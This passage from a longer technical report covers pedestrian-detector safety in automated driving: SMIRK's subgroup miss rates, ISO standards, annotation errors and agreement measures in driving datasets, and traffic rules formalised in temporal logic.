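In SMIRK's verification results, the average miss rate was below the 7% limit, but the rate for the construction worker appears to have exceeded it. Adding the cage raised the number of missed images of him from 54 to 2,600, while for the businesswoman it rose only from 74 to 87. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If the three figures appear about equally often, roughly 31,000 images at that range show the construction worker, so SMIRK missed him in about 8% of them, compared with an average of 3.2% over all three figures.

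Borg and colleagues do not report this percentage. They did apply the limits separately to children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 metres. The cage probably rejected the construction worker because his clothes resembled nothing in the training data. Once the cage rejects an object, it ignores that object in all later images, so one odd frame can cause a long series of misses. SMIRK did brake for him all four times in the full simulations, but the rejection is still a concern because cars will meet road workers on country roads.

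Tests on real photographs show larger differences. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight published detectors on street images. They labelled pedestrians by apparent age and gender themselves and used existing labels for skin tone. The table gives the average share of pedestrians missed.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
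| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The most consistent result is that detectors perform worse on children than on adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), an early audit, had also found it. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they occupy fewer pixels. The gender gap was significant only at night.

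The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, but three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites other research that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light.

One of the better detectors, Cascade R-CNN, shows how a subgroup can disappear in an average. It missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with age labels were children, so its overall miss rate was about 5.8%. By SMIRK's 7% limit it would pass while missing more than a quarter of the children. (The comparison is only illustrative, since SMIRK's limit applies within 50 metres and these images do not give distances.)

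Pose matters as well as age, gender and skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and compared the results by pose. The detectors tended to miss people more often when they stood with their legs together or appeared from the side, as people crossing in front of a car usually do. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A version of Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, but at a medium confidence threshold it still missed 8.1% of pedestrians overall, and its miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when the right knee was hidden than when it was visible.

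These were research detectors working on individual camera images. A production vehicle may also use lidar and radar, and it has many chances to detect the same person, so the miss rates do not translate directly into collisions. They do show that a requirement should limit the miss rate for each group as well as the average.

Such a requirement needs more data. By the calculation used earlier for the 299 recordings, a tester would need 42 independent children in each lighting condition, without a single miss, to show with about 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 7%. Li and colleagues had only about 70 children at night. Somebody also has to choose which groups to compare. None of SMIRK's eight figures uses a wheelchair. Its testers compared men with women, but their only man was the construction worker, so a reader could easily mistake a problem with clothing for one with gender.

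Developers can also address group differences before testing. Training produces many versions of a network, and developers use a formula to choose which one to keep. Borg and colleagues note that the formula could include fairness, but they used a single measure of average precision because it was easier to interpret.

### What the standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide up the safety of a component like this.

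| Document | Hazards covered | What it means for the detector | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Controls on the hardware and conventional software around it | The camera fails |
| ISO 21448 | Hazardous behaviour without a malfunction, including foreseeable misuse | Find the conditions that trigger errors, test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones and redesign if the risk is too high | The camera works, but the detector misses someone in unusual clothes |
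| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Hazards that arise from AI components | Set safety requirements for the AI, check the quality and coverage of its data, and monitor it in use | The training data contain no such clothes |

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. It finds the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning in ISO/PAS 8800, which recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and training on altered copies of images. However, the paper concludes that existing standards do not fully cover the weaknesses of these networks.

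ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the two older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, explains that conventional code stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of an AI system. In SMIRK, the code that calculates the time to collision would therefore fall under ISO 26262, and the two neural networks under ISO/PAS 8800. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the AI requirements from sources including the wider system's safety requirements for the AI, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses that appear in operation.

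SMIRK predates ISO/PAS 8800. Its developers followed ISO 21448 together with AMLAS and found that the two work well together because ISO 21448 covers the whole system and AMLAS specifies the evidence for the learned part. They did not attempt to comply with ISO 26262. RISE, the Swedish research institute that publishes SMIRK, assumes that the surrounding development process meets that standard.

### Where the numbers come from

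None of these documents explains why a detector may miss 7% of pedestrians rather than 2%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which nobody has done for Level 3 systems.

SMIRK's engineers took most of their limits from existing work. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research inspired the limits on misses and false detections. Borg and colleagues showed in a feasibility study and system tests that SMIRK can achieve 93%, but they did not derive that figure from a rate of deaths or injuries that the public had accepted. So a small project team made the ethical choice between more missed pedestrians and more ghost braking.

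Nothing appears on the simulator's roads unless somebody adds it to a script, so the detector never had to tell a pedestrian from a signpost, a shrub or a deer. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature. RISE warns that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle under any circumstances. Liability was a concern even in simulation, and the industrial partners were so reluctant to be named that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Removing it was probably necessary for publication, but is hard to reconcile with the principle of accountability.

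### Larger systems

AMLAS suits components like SMIRK's detector, which learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS safety requirements always concern performance and robustness. Fairness can therefore be expressed as a difference in miss rates between groups, but there is no obvious way to include a principle such as informed consent.

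Researchers have since proposed methods that cover more than a single component. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a general safety-case method, to cover whole vehicles. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* offers statistical methods that largely apply whether or not a component uses machine learning, but developers of learned components must take extra care that good results are not merely due to overfitting.

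End-to-end systems are harder to specify the way SMIRK was, since a tester may have to set limits on the whole vehicle's behaviour instead, such as how often it brakes in time. Large language models are also difficult to specify, because a carmaker may buy the model from a company that trained it for general use. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines their use in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete, particularly for slow responses and for keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values. ISO/PAS 8800 covers alignment with human values in only a few short sections. Some of the work has to happen while the provider is training the model, before the carmaker's safety engineers are involved.

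## Annotators of driving data: instructions, disagreement and errors

The labels for SMIRK came from a simulator, but recordings of real streets are labelled by people who follow written instructions on what to label and how. In *RE for AI in Practice* ("RE" stands for requirements engineering), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) treat these instructions as technical requirements. They held 19 interviews with 20 practitioners from six companies and four research organisations in Europe. The companies included a carmaker, suppliers of driving software and an annotation firm.

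### Five problems with the instructions

The interviewees described five problems: edge cases, ambiguity, changing instructions, inconsistency and scarce resources.

Edge cases, which are rare or unclear scenes that the standard instructions do not settle, came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One example is whether a construction worker who is on foot in the road, but not travelling anywhere, counts as a pedestrian. If half the annotators leave him out, a detector learns from contradictory examples of people in high-visibility jackets. Writing a rule for every such case makes the instructions very long. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same interviews, quotes an expert at the annotation firm who thinks nobody should have to read 140 pages of guidelines.

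Ordinary scenes can be ambiguous too. One set of guidelines required annotators to label "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining relevance, and annotators interpreted the word differently. For example, they might disagree about whether a woman waiting on the far pavement is relevant.

Instructions also change during a project. If a client wants annotators to record a new property, finished batches go back for correction, and the annotators may not receive updated documents or training. The dataset can then contain a mix of labels made under the old and new instructions.

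Inconsistency often starts before annotators see the instructions, which may pass from a carmaker through several suppliers and lose details on the way. Many annotators also don't know what their labels are for, although the purpose affects which mistakes matter. One validation expert warned that boxes drawn too small cause problems in collision avoidance, so an annotator who knew this use could err on the large side. One project used a list of classes from the United States that didn't include trams.

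Scarce resources make the other problems worse. A quality expert said that manual checks fell from 10% to 5%, and a data scientist said that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as proper labelling would have. A research engineer said that saving days on annotation led to months of model debugging.

Even checking 10% of the labels leaves most errors in place, because nobody looks at the other 90%. A check is more useful for revealing patterns of mistakes, though a smaller sample is worse at revealing rare ones. In a hypothetical batch of 100,000 labels, 40 of which are for wheelchair users, a random 10% sample contains four of these on average and a 5% sample contains two.

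### Pay, quotas and recommendations

Interviewees linked poor annotation quality to the way companies employ annotators. The work pays badly and offers poor career prospects, so companies struggle to attract people with specialist knowledge and have to train generalists for each project. Many leave, and the company must then train replacements.

Annotators with quotas sometimes skip edge cases. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured an average of 44 seconds for each box around a person. At that rate, an annotator who spends three minutes on a half-hidden figure could have drawn about four other boxes, while skipping the figure has no consequence for the annotator unless a reviewer checks the image.

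Little information about annotators' wages is public. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that labelling nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, took about 7,937 hours and cost 100,000 US dollars, or about $12.60 an hour. Annotators earned less than this if the cost also covered the labelling company's managers, software and profit.

Saeeda and colleagues group the practitioners' recommendations under legal and ethical compliance, better guidelines, and quality assurance. The practitioners recommend that companies involve lawyers and safety experts before labelling starts, so that the rules need fewer changes later. They also recommend that companies test instructions on annotators, add pictures of difficult cases, explain what the labels are for, and record every change. Several people should review unclear cases, and annotators might get bonuses for quality instead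 of speed. One interviewee wanted fairness to be a system requirement, like safety.

These are sensible suggestions, but interviews can't show how well they work. Nobody measured error rates before and after a company adopted one. The threefold cost of rework is one data scientist's figure, and the number of interviews that mention a problem doesn't measure the harm it does. The sample also probably includes nobody who labels images for a living. Judging by their job titles, the interviewees manage, buy, use or study annotations. An annotator might give other reasons for skipping a difficult figure, such as a supervisor who doesn't answer questions.

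### Measuring agreement

One way to test an instruction is to have two people follow it independently and compare their labels. The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of items to which they give the same label, but two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree. The expected share, p_e, is how often they would agree if each chose answers at random but gave each answer as often as before.

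Suppose two annotators look at 100 half-hidden figures and decide whether each is a pedestrian.

| | Second says "pedestrian" | Second says "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says "pedestrian" | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First says "not" | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

- They agree on 40 + 35 = 75 figures, so p_o = 0.75.
- By chance, both would say "pedestrian" for 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the figures and both would say "not" for 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, so p_e = 0.50.
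- Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

The annotators therefore achieved half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two annotators both label 90 figures "pedestrian" and two "not", and each labels four figures "pedestrian" that the other labels "not". They agree on 92% of the figures, but the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is about 0.89, so kappa is only 0.29. Of the ten figures that at least one annotator labels "not", they agree on only two.

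Kappa is easy to confuse with percentage agreement. Two members of Saeeda and colleagues' team coded the interview transcripts independently, and the paper on annotation quality gives their kappa as 0.8, "corresponding to 80% agreement". That would be true only if chance agreement were zero. With a chance agreement of 0.5, a kappa of 0.8 means that the two coders agreed on 90% of the items.

Neither measure shows whether the labels are right. Two annotators who both leave out every construction worker agree perfectly.

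### Agreement on hard judgements

People agree well about objects they can see clearly and much less about what a scene means for a driver. For *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), Yoshihara, Jiang and colleagues gave two experienced drivers the same manual and 200 dashcam images to annotate. In the four example scenes the paper describes, the annotators always agreed on whether a stop sign faced the car, but they differed once on traffic density and once on how well the driver could see into an intersection. Four scenes are too few to measure agreement, but larger counts also show frequent disagreement about judgements of this kind.

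Studies with more than two annotators often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can count close answers as partial agreement. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) describes values above 0.80 as strong and values from 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable. Its three annotators judged, among other things, whether an emergency-braking system's activations were desirable. They gave identical ratings for just over two-thirds of the activations. They saw only overhead replays with road users drawn as boxes, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information.

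In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators marked the acceptable driving options in each scene. Their answers differed in 21.5% of 1,768 samples and in 35.6% of those with a road hazard, where agreement (alpha) was 0.69. Even one extra option in one annotator's answer counted as a disagreement.

A pedestrian's intention is even harder to annotate because nobody can see it. For *PSI*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021) recruited 74 licensed drivers aged 19 to 77 to watch 15-second videos of encounters between cars and pedestrians. Between 9 and 24 drivers watched each of the 196 videos. At every moment, they had to say whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car before it arrived, or say that they weren't sure.

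The researchers measured disagreement as the share of annotators who did not choose the most popular answer. Averaged over the video, disagreement was below 20% in more than 58% of cases. But in more than 30% of cases it rose above 50% at some point, so no answer had a majority at that moment. A single label for the whole video would hide these moments, which may be when a car has to decide whether to slow down. The videos came from encounters in which the car and the pedestrian would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction, so annotators would probably disagree less about ordinary encounters.

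People standing still seem to cause much of the difficulty. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024), 78% of the test samples labelled "unsure" contained pedestrians who were mainly standing. Annotators then have to rely on clues other than movement, such as the person's pose, the distance to the kerb or a nearby bus stop. More detailed instructions could make annotators interpret these clues the same way, but wouldn't ensure that they judge correctly what the person wants.

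### Errors in public datasets

Researchers have audited several public datasets by relabelling them. The best-studied is KITTI, a collection of street images recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) checked the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. Annotators first searched for every visible human, and groups of 11 then answered short questions about each box. The original data contained 896 pedestrian labels. The audit found 228 more pedestrians with no label and 156 whose boxes fitted badly.

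These numbers depend heavily on what counts as an error. KITTI's annotators marked some regions as "don't care", meaning they contained unlabelled objects. If an auditor includes those regions and counts people of any size whom at least half the annotators considered pedestrians, the number of missing pedestrians rises to 683. If the auditor excludes those regions and counts only people who are at least 40 pixels tall and have at least an 80% probability of being pedestrians, the number falls to 42.

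*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the audit to all of KITTI's labelled images and seven object classes, and also checked Cityscapes, a dataset of European city streets. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original labels. The loose count includes objects of any size with a probability of at least 50%, while the strict count includes only those at least 40 pixels high with a probability of at least 80%.

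| Error | KITTI, loose | KITTI, strict | Cityscapes, loose | Cityscapes, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object has no label | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,229 (3.6%) |
| Box in the wrong place | 7,167 (18.1%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 1,318 (2.1%) |
| Wrong class | 1,026 (2.6%) | 479 (1.2%) | 85 (0.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

The 22,710 objects missing from KITTI should not all be counted as mistakes, since the original annotators deliberately left many of them out. But the strict count is too lenient for some purposes, because it leaves out pedestrians whom a car at 50 km/h would already have to brake for. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 721 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 31 metres. Chan and colleagues took 46.5 metres as the braking distance at 50 km/h.

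Smaller audits also found many errors. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes how relabelling 97 KITTI images increased the number of boxes from 566 to 955. Nearly all the added boxes marked cars that were distant, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The researchers' tool also found a motorcycle that an internal audit had missed, close to an autonomous vehicle. *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) cites an estimate that at least 5.69% of the lidar points in the nuScenes validation data are mislabelled.

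Some errors come from the labelling method rather than from carelessness. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, studied boxes around moving vehicles. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second per scan, and a car at 30 metres per second travels three metres in that time. The dataset gives all the boxes in a scan the same time stamp. If an annotator fits a box around laser points recorded slightly before or after that time, the box looks perfect on the screen but is in the wrong place for its time stamp.

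Justo Miro and colleagues estimated each object's speed, acceleration and turning, worked out where its laser points would have been at the time stamp, and moved the box to fit those points while keeping the object's path physically possible. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel, and the error grew with speed. Nearby vehicles were affected as much as distant ones. The study covered only ten sequences from each of three datasets, and the researchers chose the ten fastest from Argoverse 2, so the average error over a whole dataset is probably smaller.

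### What label errors do to a detector

Random errors in training data do less damage than one might expect. In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, Chadwick and Newman (2019) added errors to KITTI's training labels and measured how well a detector trained on them found cars. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it makes more false detections. The detector scored 62.9 when trained without added errors.

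| Error added to the training labels | Score, 25% probability | Score, 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes removed | 59.3 | 51.8 |
| Boxes moved and resized | 57.7 | 50.2 |
| One false box added to an image | 56.0 | 58.7 |
| Wrong classes throughout an image | 50.6 | 38.5 |
| Boxes removed, moved and added | 45.7 | 31.7 |

With half the boxes removed, the detector lost only about 11 points. The score for false boxes is higher at 50% than at 25%, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Chadwick and Newman then reduced the damage with a version of "co-teaching", in which two networks train side by side and labels that fit badly with what one has learned so far are ignored in training the other. This raised the score in the worst case from 31.7 to 60.5.

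Random labelling errors are tolerable because correct examples outweigh them. If annotators overlook every second construction worker, the detector can still learn from the other half. But if the instructions exclude construction workers, it has no correct examples of them, and more data labelled under the same instructions won't help. Co-teaching probably wouldn't help either, since it relies on wrong labels standing out from the rest. It might discard the few correct labels of an unusual group because they don't fit the pattern.

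The clearest experiments on this difference come from medicine. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, altered the outlines of brain tumours in training scans and found that networks coped fairly well with unbiased errors but were sensitive to biased ones. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) found the same for ultrasound images of the heart. Heart scans are more uniform than street scenes, so the size of the effect may be different in driving data, but biased errors are probably still more harmful than unbiased ones. Experts who reviewed Saeeda and colleagues' list of annotation errors also considered systematic mislabelling among the most damaging.

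### Errors in the test data

A good test can reveal the damage that errors in training data do to a detector, but errors in test data make the test itself unreliable. In an invented example, 1,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and annotators overlook 100 of them, mostly people in shadow or behind parked cars. The detector misses 40 of the 900 labelled pedestrians and 60 of the 100 unlabelled ones. Its measured miss rate is 40 ÷ 900, or 4.4%, which would meet SMIRK's limit of 7%, but its true miss rate is 10%. The test also counts the 40 unlabelled pedestrians the detector found as false detections, so a developer trying to reduce false detections might make the detector ignore such pedestrians.

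Chadwick and Newman trained a detector on labels that another detector had produced automatically. It scored 52.8 on test images with automatic labels but only 30.2 on a hand-labelled subset. The hand-labelled images may have been harder, which would explain some of the drop. But if the same automatic labeller produces both the training and test labels, mistakes the detector has learned from it will also be counted as correct.

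The 2026 audit by Penquitt and colleagues shows how a dataset's conventions can have the same effect. They scored detectors against KITTI's original labels and against their own more complete ones. RT-DETR-L, which was trained on KITTI's labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from written descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The detectors trained on KITTI had apparently learned to ignore what its annotators ignored, which raised their scores on the original test. Penquitt and colleagues say that rankings stayed largely stable across their datasets, but on KITTI the best detector under the old labels was no longer the best under the new ones. Much of the change comes from scoring regions that the original test excluded on purpose, so RT-DETR-L may still be useful despite its fall to 27.3.

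Misplaced boxes can also determine which detector scores best. Justo Miro and colleagues shifted the test boxes in Argoverse 2 at random, by distances based on the errors they had found. The score of a detector called VoxelNeXt fell by 4.5 points, from 30.5 to 26.0, which is more than the 2.3 points by which it had beaten its predecessor. The test shows how sensitive the score is to misplaced boxes, but 26.0 is not a corrected score. The test applied errors from the fastest sequences to the whole test set, and it did so at random, whereas the real errors mostly follow the direction of travel.

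A threshold such as "at least 93% of pedestrians detected" is hard to interpret without an estimate of the errors in the reference labels. For a test set, the data checks in ISO/PAS 8800 should cover how many people the annotators missed and which ones.

### Asking more people

Having several people label the same object reduces errors if there are enough of them and they answer a clear question. Penquitt and colleagues collected an average of 48 answers for each box in their 2025 audit. Finding and drawing a box took about 104 seconds of work, and checking it took another 125. A quicker check, in which 11 people answered "Is the object a pedestrian?", took 38 seconds but introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

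Eleven answers are too few for unclear cases. If six people say "pedestrian" and five say "not", one person's mistake can change the majority. With 11 answers per box, the 95% confidence interval for the share saying "pedestrian" was 0.41 wide on average, and with 48 answers it was still 0.24 wide. A company can save money by asking for more answers only where the first ones disagree, as Penquitt and colleagues did, but it will miss cases in which the first annotators all make the same mistake.

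Penquitt and colleagues got clearer answers by splitting the question in two, asking first whether the object was a real human and then what the person was doing. If 10 of 11 people say "human" and 9 of 11 say "standing or walking", the probability that the box contains a pedestrian is 10/11 × 9/11, or about 74%. An engineer can also see where the doubt lies, which the single question "Is it a pedestrian?" would not show. A low first number suggests a poor image, and a low second number suggests an unclear activity.

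### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can store the full distribution of annotators' answers as a "soft label" instead of keeping only the majority answer. If eight of 11 annotators say "pedestrian", the label is 73% pedestrian. A detector trained on these labels can learn to be less confident about ambiguous objects, and a tester can check whether its confidence matches the level of agreement among annotators.

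Using annotators' disagreement in training has so far brought modest benefits for driving. Jing and colleagues used disagreement about their videos to give uncertain moments less weight in training. Their model's accuracy in predicting whether a pedestrian intended to cross rose from 60.3% to 61.7%. A simpler model improved more, from 56.7% to 59.0%. In early experiments by Penquitt and colleagues, training on soft labels also brought only slight improvements, which they attribute to training methods designed for labels with a single answer.

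Giving doubtful cases less weight is also questionable for safety. A car should be especially careful about a person who might step into the road, even if the developer regards disagreement between annotators as noise. With the invented figures used earlier for Chan and colleagues' rule, software should classify an object as human whenever the probability exceeds 4.8%. If vote shares are treated as probabilities, one vote out of 11 (9.1%) is enough. A developer who keeps only the majority answer discards the information needed to apply this rule.

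A soft label also doesn't show why annotators disagreed. A blurred shape at night and a construction worker in bright sunshine may both get 50%. In the first case, the uncertainty is real and the detector should learn it. In the second, everyone can see what is there, but the instructions don't specify which label to use. The remedy is to correct the instructions and relabel the construction workers.

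### Instructions with version numbers

To correct labels after a rule has changed, a company has to know which labels followed the old rule. Saeeda and colleagues recommend keeping a record of changes and linking each batch of labels to the version of the rules that its annotators used. One interviewee said that their team had been unable to trace which version of its annotations caused which problem, and that version conflicts had destroyed 15% of its lidar annotations. In annotation work, such a record is also a practical form of the traceability that the European Commission's expert group asked for.

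A versioned instruction can include its own test, as in this invented example:

> Under version 4.2 of these instructions, annotators must label every person on foot as "pedestrian", including people working in the road. In each batch, two annotators independently label the same 500 figures. The batch passes if kappa is at least 0.8 and each annotator correctly labels all 59 road workers whom experts have labelled in advance.

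Agreement alone would not be enough, because both annotators might still follow version 4.1 and leave the workers out. The 59 known cases are included to detect this. Like the 299 recordings earlier, their number is based on a threshold. An annotator who labels only 95% of road workers correctly would get all 59 right less than 5% of the time. The annotators must not be able to tell which figures belong to the test. Somebody also still has to decide that road workers are pedestrians, because a version number only records that decision.

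### Automatic labels and human review

Large models can now produce a first set of labels for people to review. This saves work, but reviewers may simply accept the labels they see. An interviewee in Saeeda and colleagues' study said that annotators had "over-trusted tool outputs". In a 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues asked some people to confirm or correct a suggested class and others to choose a class without a suggestion. The suggestion raised the share choosing that class by about 6 percentage points for Cityscapes objects and almost 17 points for kitchen objects in a general dataset, but there was no such effect for KITTI. The bias seems to be stronger when objects are hard to tell apart, which is also when review matters most.

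Software can also direct reviewers to suspicious labels. *AutoVDC* (2025) used vision-language models to look for errors and found 39 genuine ones in its KITTI test set, including a van labelled as a car. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2026) found that its method reliably exposed wrong classes but did poorly on misplaced boxes. This limits its usefulness, because wrong classes were the rarest type of error in both KITTI and Cityscapes.

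Missing labels are difficult to find automatically because a tool has to detect the object that the annotator overlooked. A pedestrian whom an annotator missed in the shadows is often hard for a detector to find too. In the 2025 audit by Penquitt and colleagues, up to 66% of the missing and badly fitting labels went undetected. The 2026 audit compared several specialised tools with a simple method that lists a detector's detections with no matching label, in order of confidence. The simple method did best, but at its best setting on Cityscapes only 28% of its suggestions were real errors, and it missed 56% of the errors in the data. Newer detectors may find more errors, but a company that uses similar models to create labels, check them and drive the car still risks missing the same objects at all three stages.

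Better models solve only part of the problem with judgements about what a driver should do. Yoshihara and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to rate the same intersections as their two human raters. Adding detailed examples to the prompt raised its agreement with them from 22% to 57%. Today's models are much stronger, but no model can match both raters when they disagree with each other, so somebody has to choose which rater's judgement to teach or keep both.

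*nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare and complicated driving situations, has an unusually careful review process. Software proposes the correct action, the road users who matter and the level of risk. One trained expert corrects these labels, and a second audits the result. According to the paper, this review still "reduces, but cannot eliminate" systematic bias from the labelling model and from the fixed list of categories. The experts also remove cases that remain ambiguous rather than force a label on them. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but excludes some of the hardest scenes from both training and testing. Vehicles will still meet such scenes on the road, where a remote assistant may have to answer a question about one while the vehicle waits.

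## Traffic law written as rules a computer can check

Traffic law contains many words that nobody has defined. For example, drivers must keep a safe distance from the car in front. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, does not clearly define that distance. Human drivers can use common sense, and a court can decide after a crash whether their judgment was good enough, but an engineer needs a number beforehand to test whether a driving system obeys the law.

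Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have worked on this problem for more than a decade. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff proposed treating traffic rules as requirements, and argued that a vehicle that provably always met them could not be held responsible for a collision. This conclusion is too strong, because a court may read the law differently from the engineer who formalised it. The requirements are still useful for testing.

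### From statute to formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote a set of rules for German motorways in four steps:

1. Collect what the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and lawyers have to say about a situation.
2. Combine these sources into one precise sentence in ordinary language, including when the rule applies. Lawyers can check the sentence at this stage.
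3. Define predicates, which are statements that a computer can evaluate as true or false from positions and speeds. For example, car A is "in front of" car B if A's rear bumper is further along the lane than B's front bumper.
4. Combine the predicates into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time.

A program called a monitor can then check the formula against any recorded drive.

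After the second step, the safe-distance rule requires a vehicle to stay far enough behind others in its lane to avoid a collision even if they suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and takes away that distance, the vehicle has three seconds to restore it. The formula, slightly simplified, is:

> G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in)) ⟹ safe distance )

The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⟹ mean "and", "not" and "if … then". In temporal logic, G means "at every moment", O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not happening at the previous moment. The formula means that at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds, the distance to it must be safe.

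### The safe distance

The formula still needs a definition of "safe distance". A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). The rear car also travels v·t during its reaction time t, before it starts to brake. To stop behind the front car, it needs a gap at least as large as the difference between the two stopping distances:

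> d = v_r²/(2a_r) − v_l²/(2a_l) + v_r·t

Here r stands for the rear car and l for the leading car. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the leading car at 25 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds.

- The rear car needs 30² / 16 = 56.25 metres to brake, plus 30 × 0.3 = 9 metres to react.
- The front car needs 25² / 16 = 39.06 metres.
- The safe distance is 56.25 + 9 − 39.06, or about 26 metres.

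With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance is about 47 metres. A car following at 35 metres obeys the law under the first assumption but breaks it under the second, although the law specifies neither number. The result depends just as much on the assumed braking rates.

| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe distance, 0.3 s reaction | Safe distance, 1 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
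| 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 24 m | 45 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 26 m | 47 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 45 m | 66 m |

Maierhofer and colleagues used the braking rates in the first row and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. They assumed that the front car brakes harder, which also keeps the formula valid. The formula compares only where the cars stop. If the rear car had much better brakes, the two could collide while both were still moving, and the formula would not show it.

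A reaction time of 0.3 seconds may be realistic for a computer, but it permits very small gaps. If an automated car follows another car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and both brake equally well, the braking distances cancel out and the safe distance is only 9 metres. The driver in front would probably consider that gap unsafe.

### How often human drivers comply

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their monitor on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

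| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without a reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| All rules tested | 36.56% |

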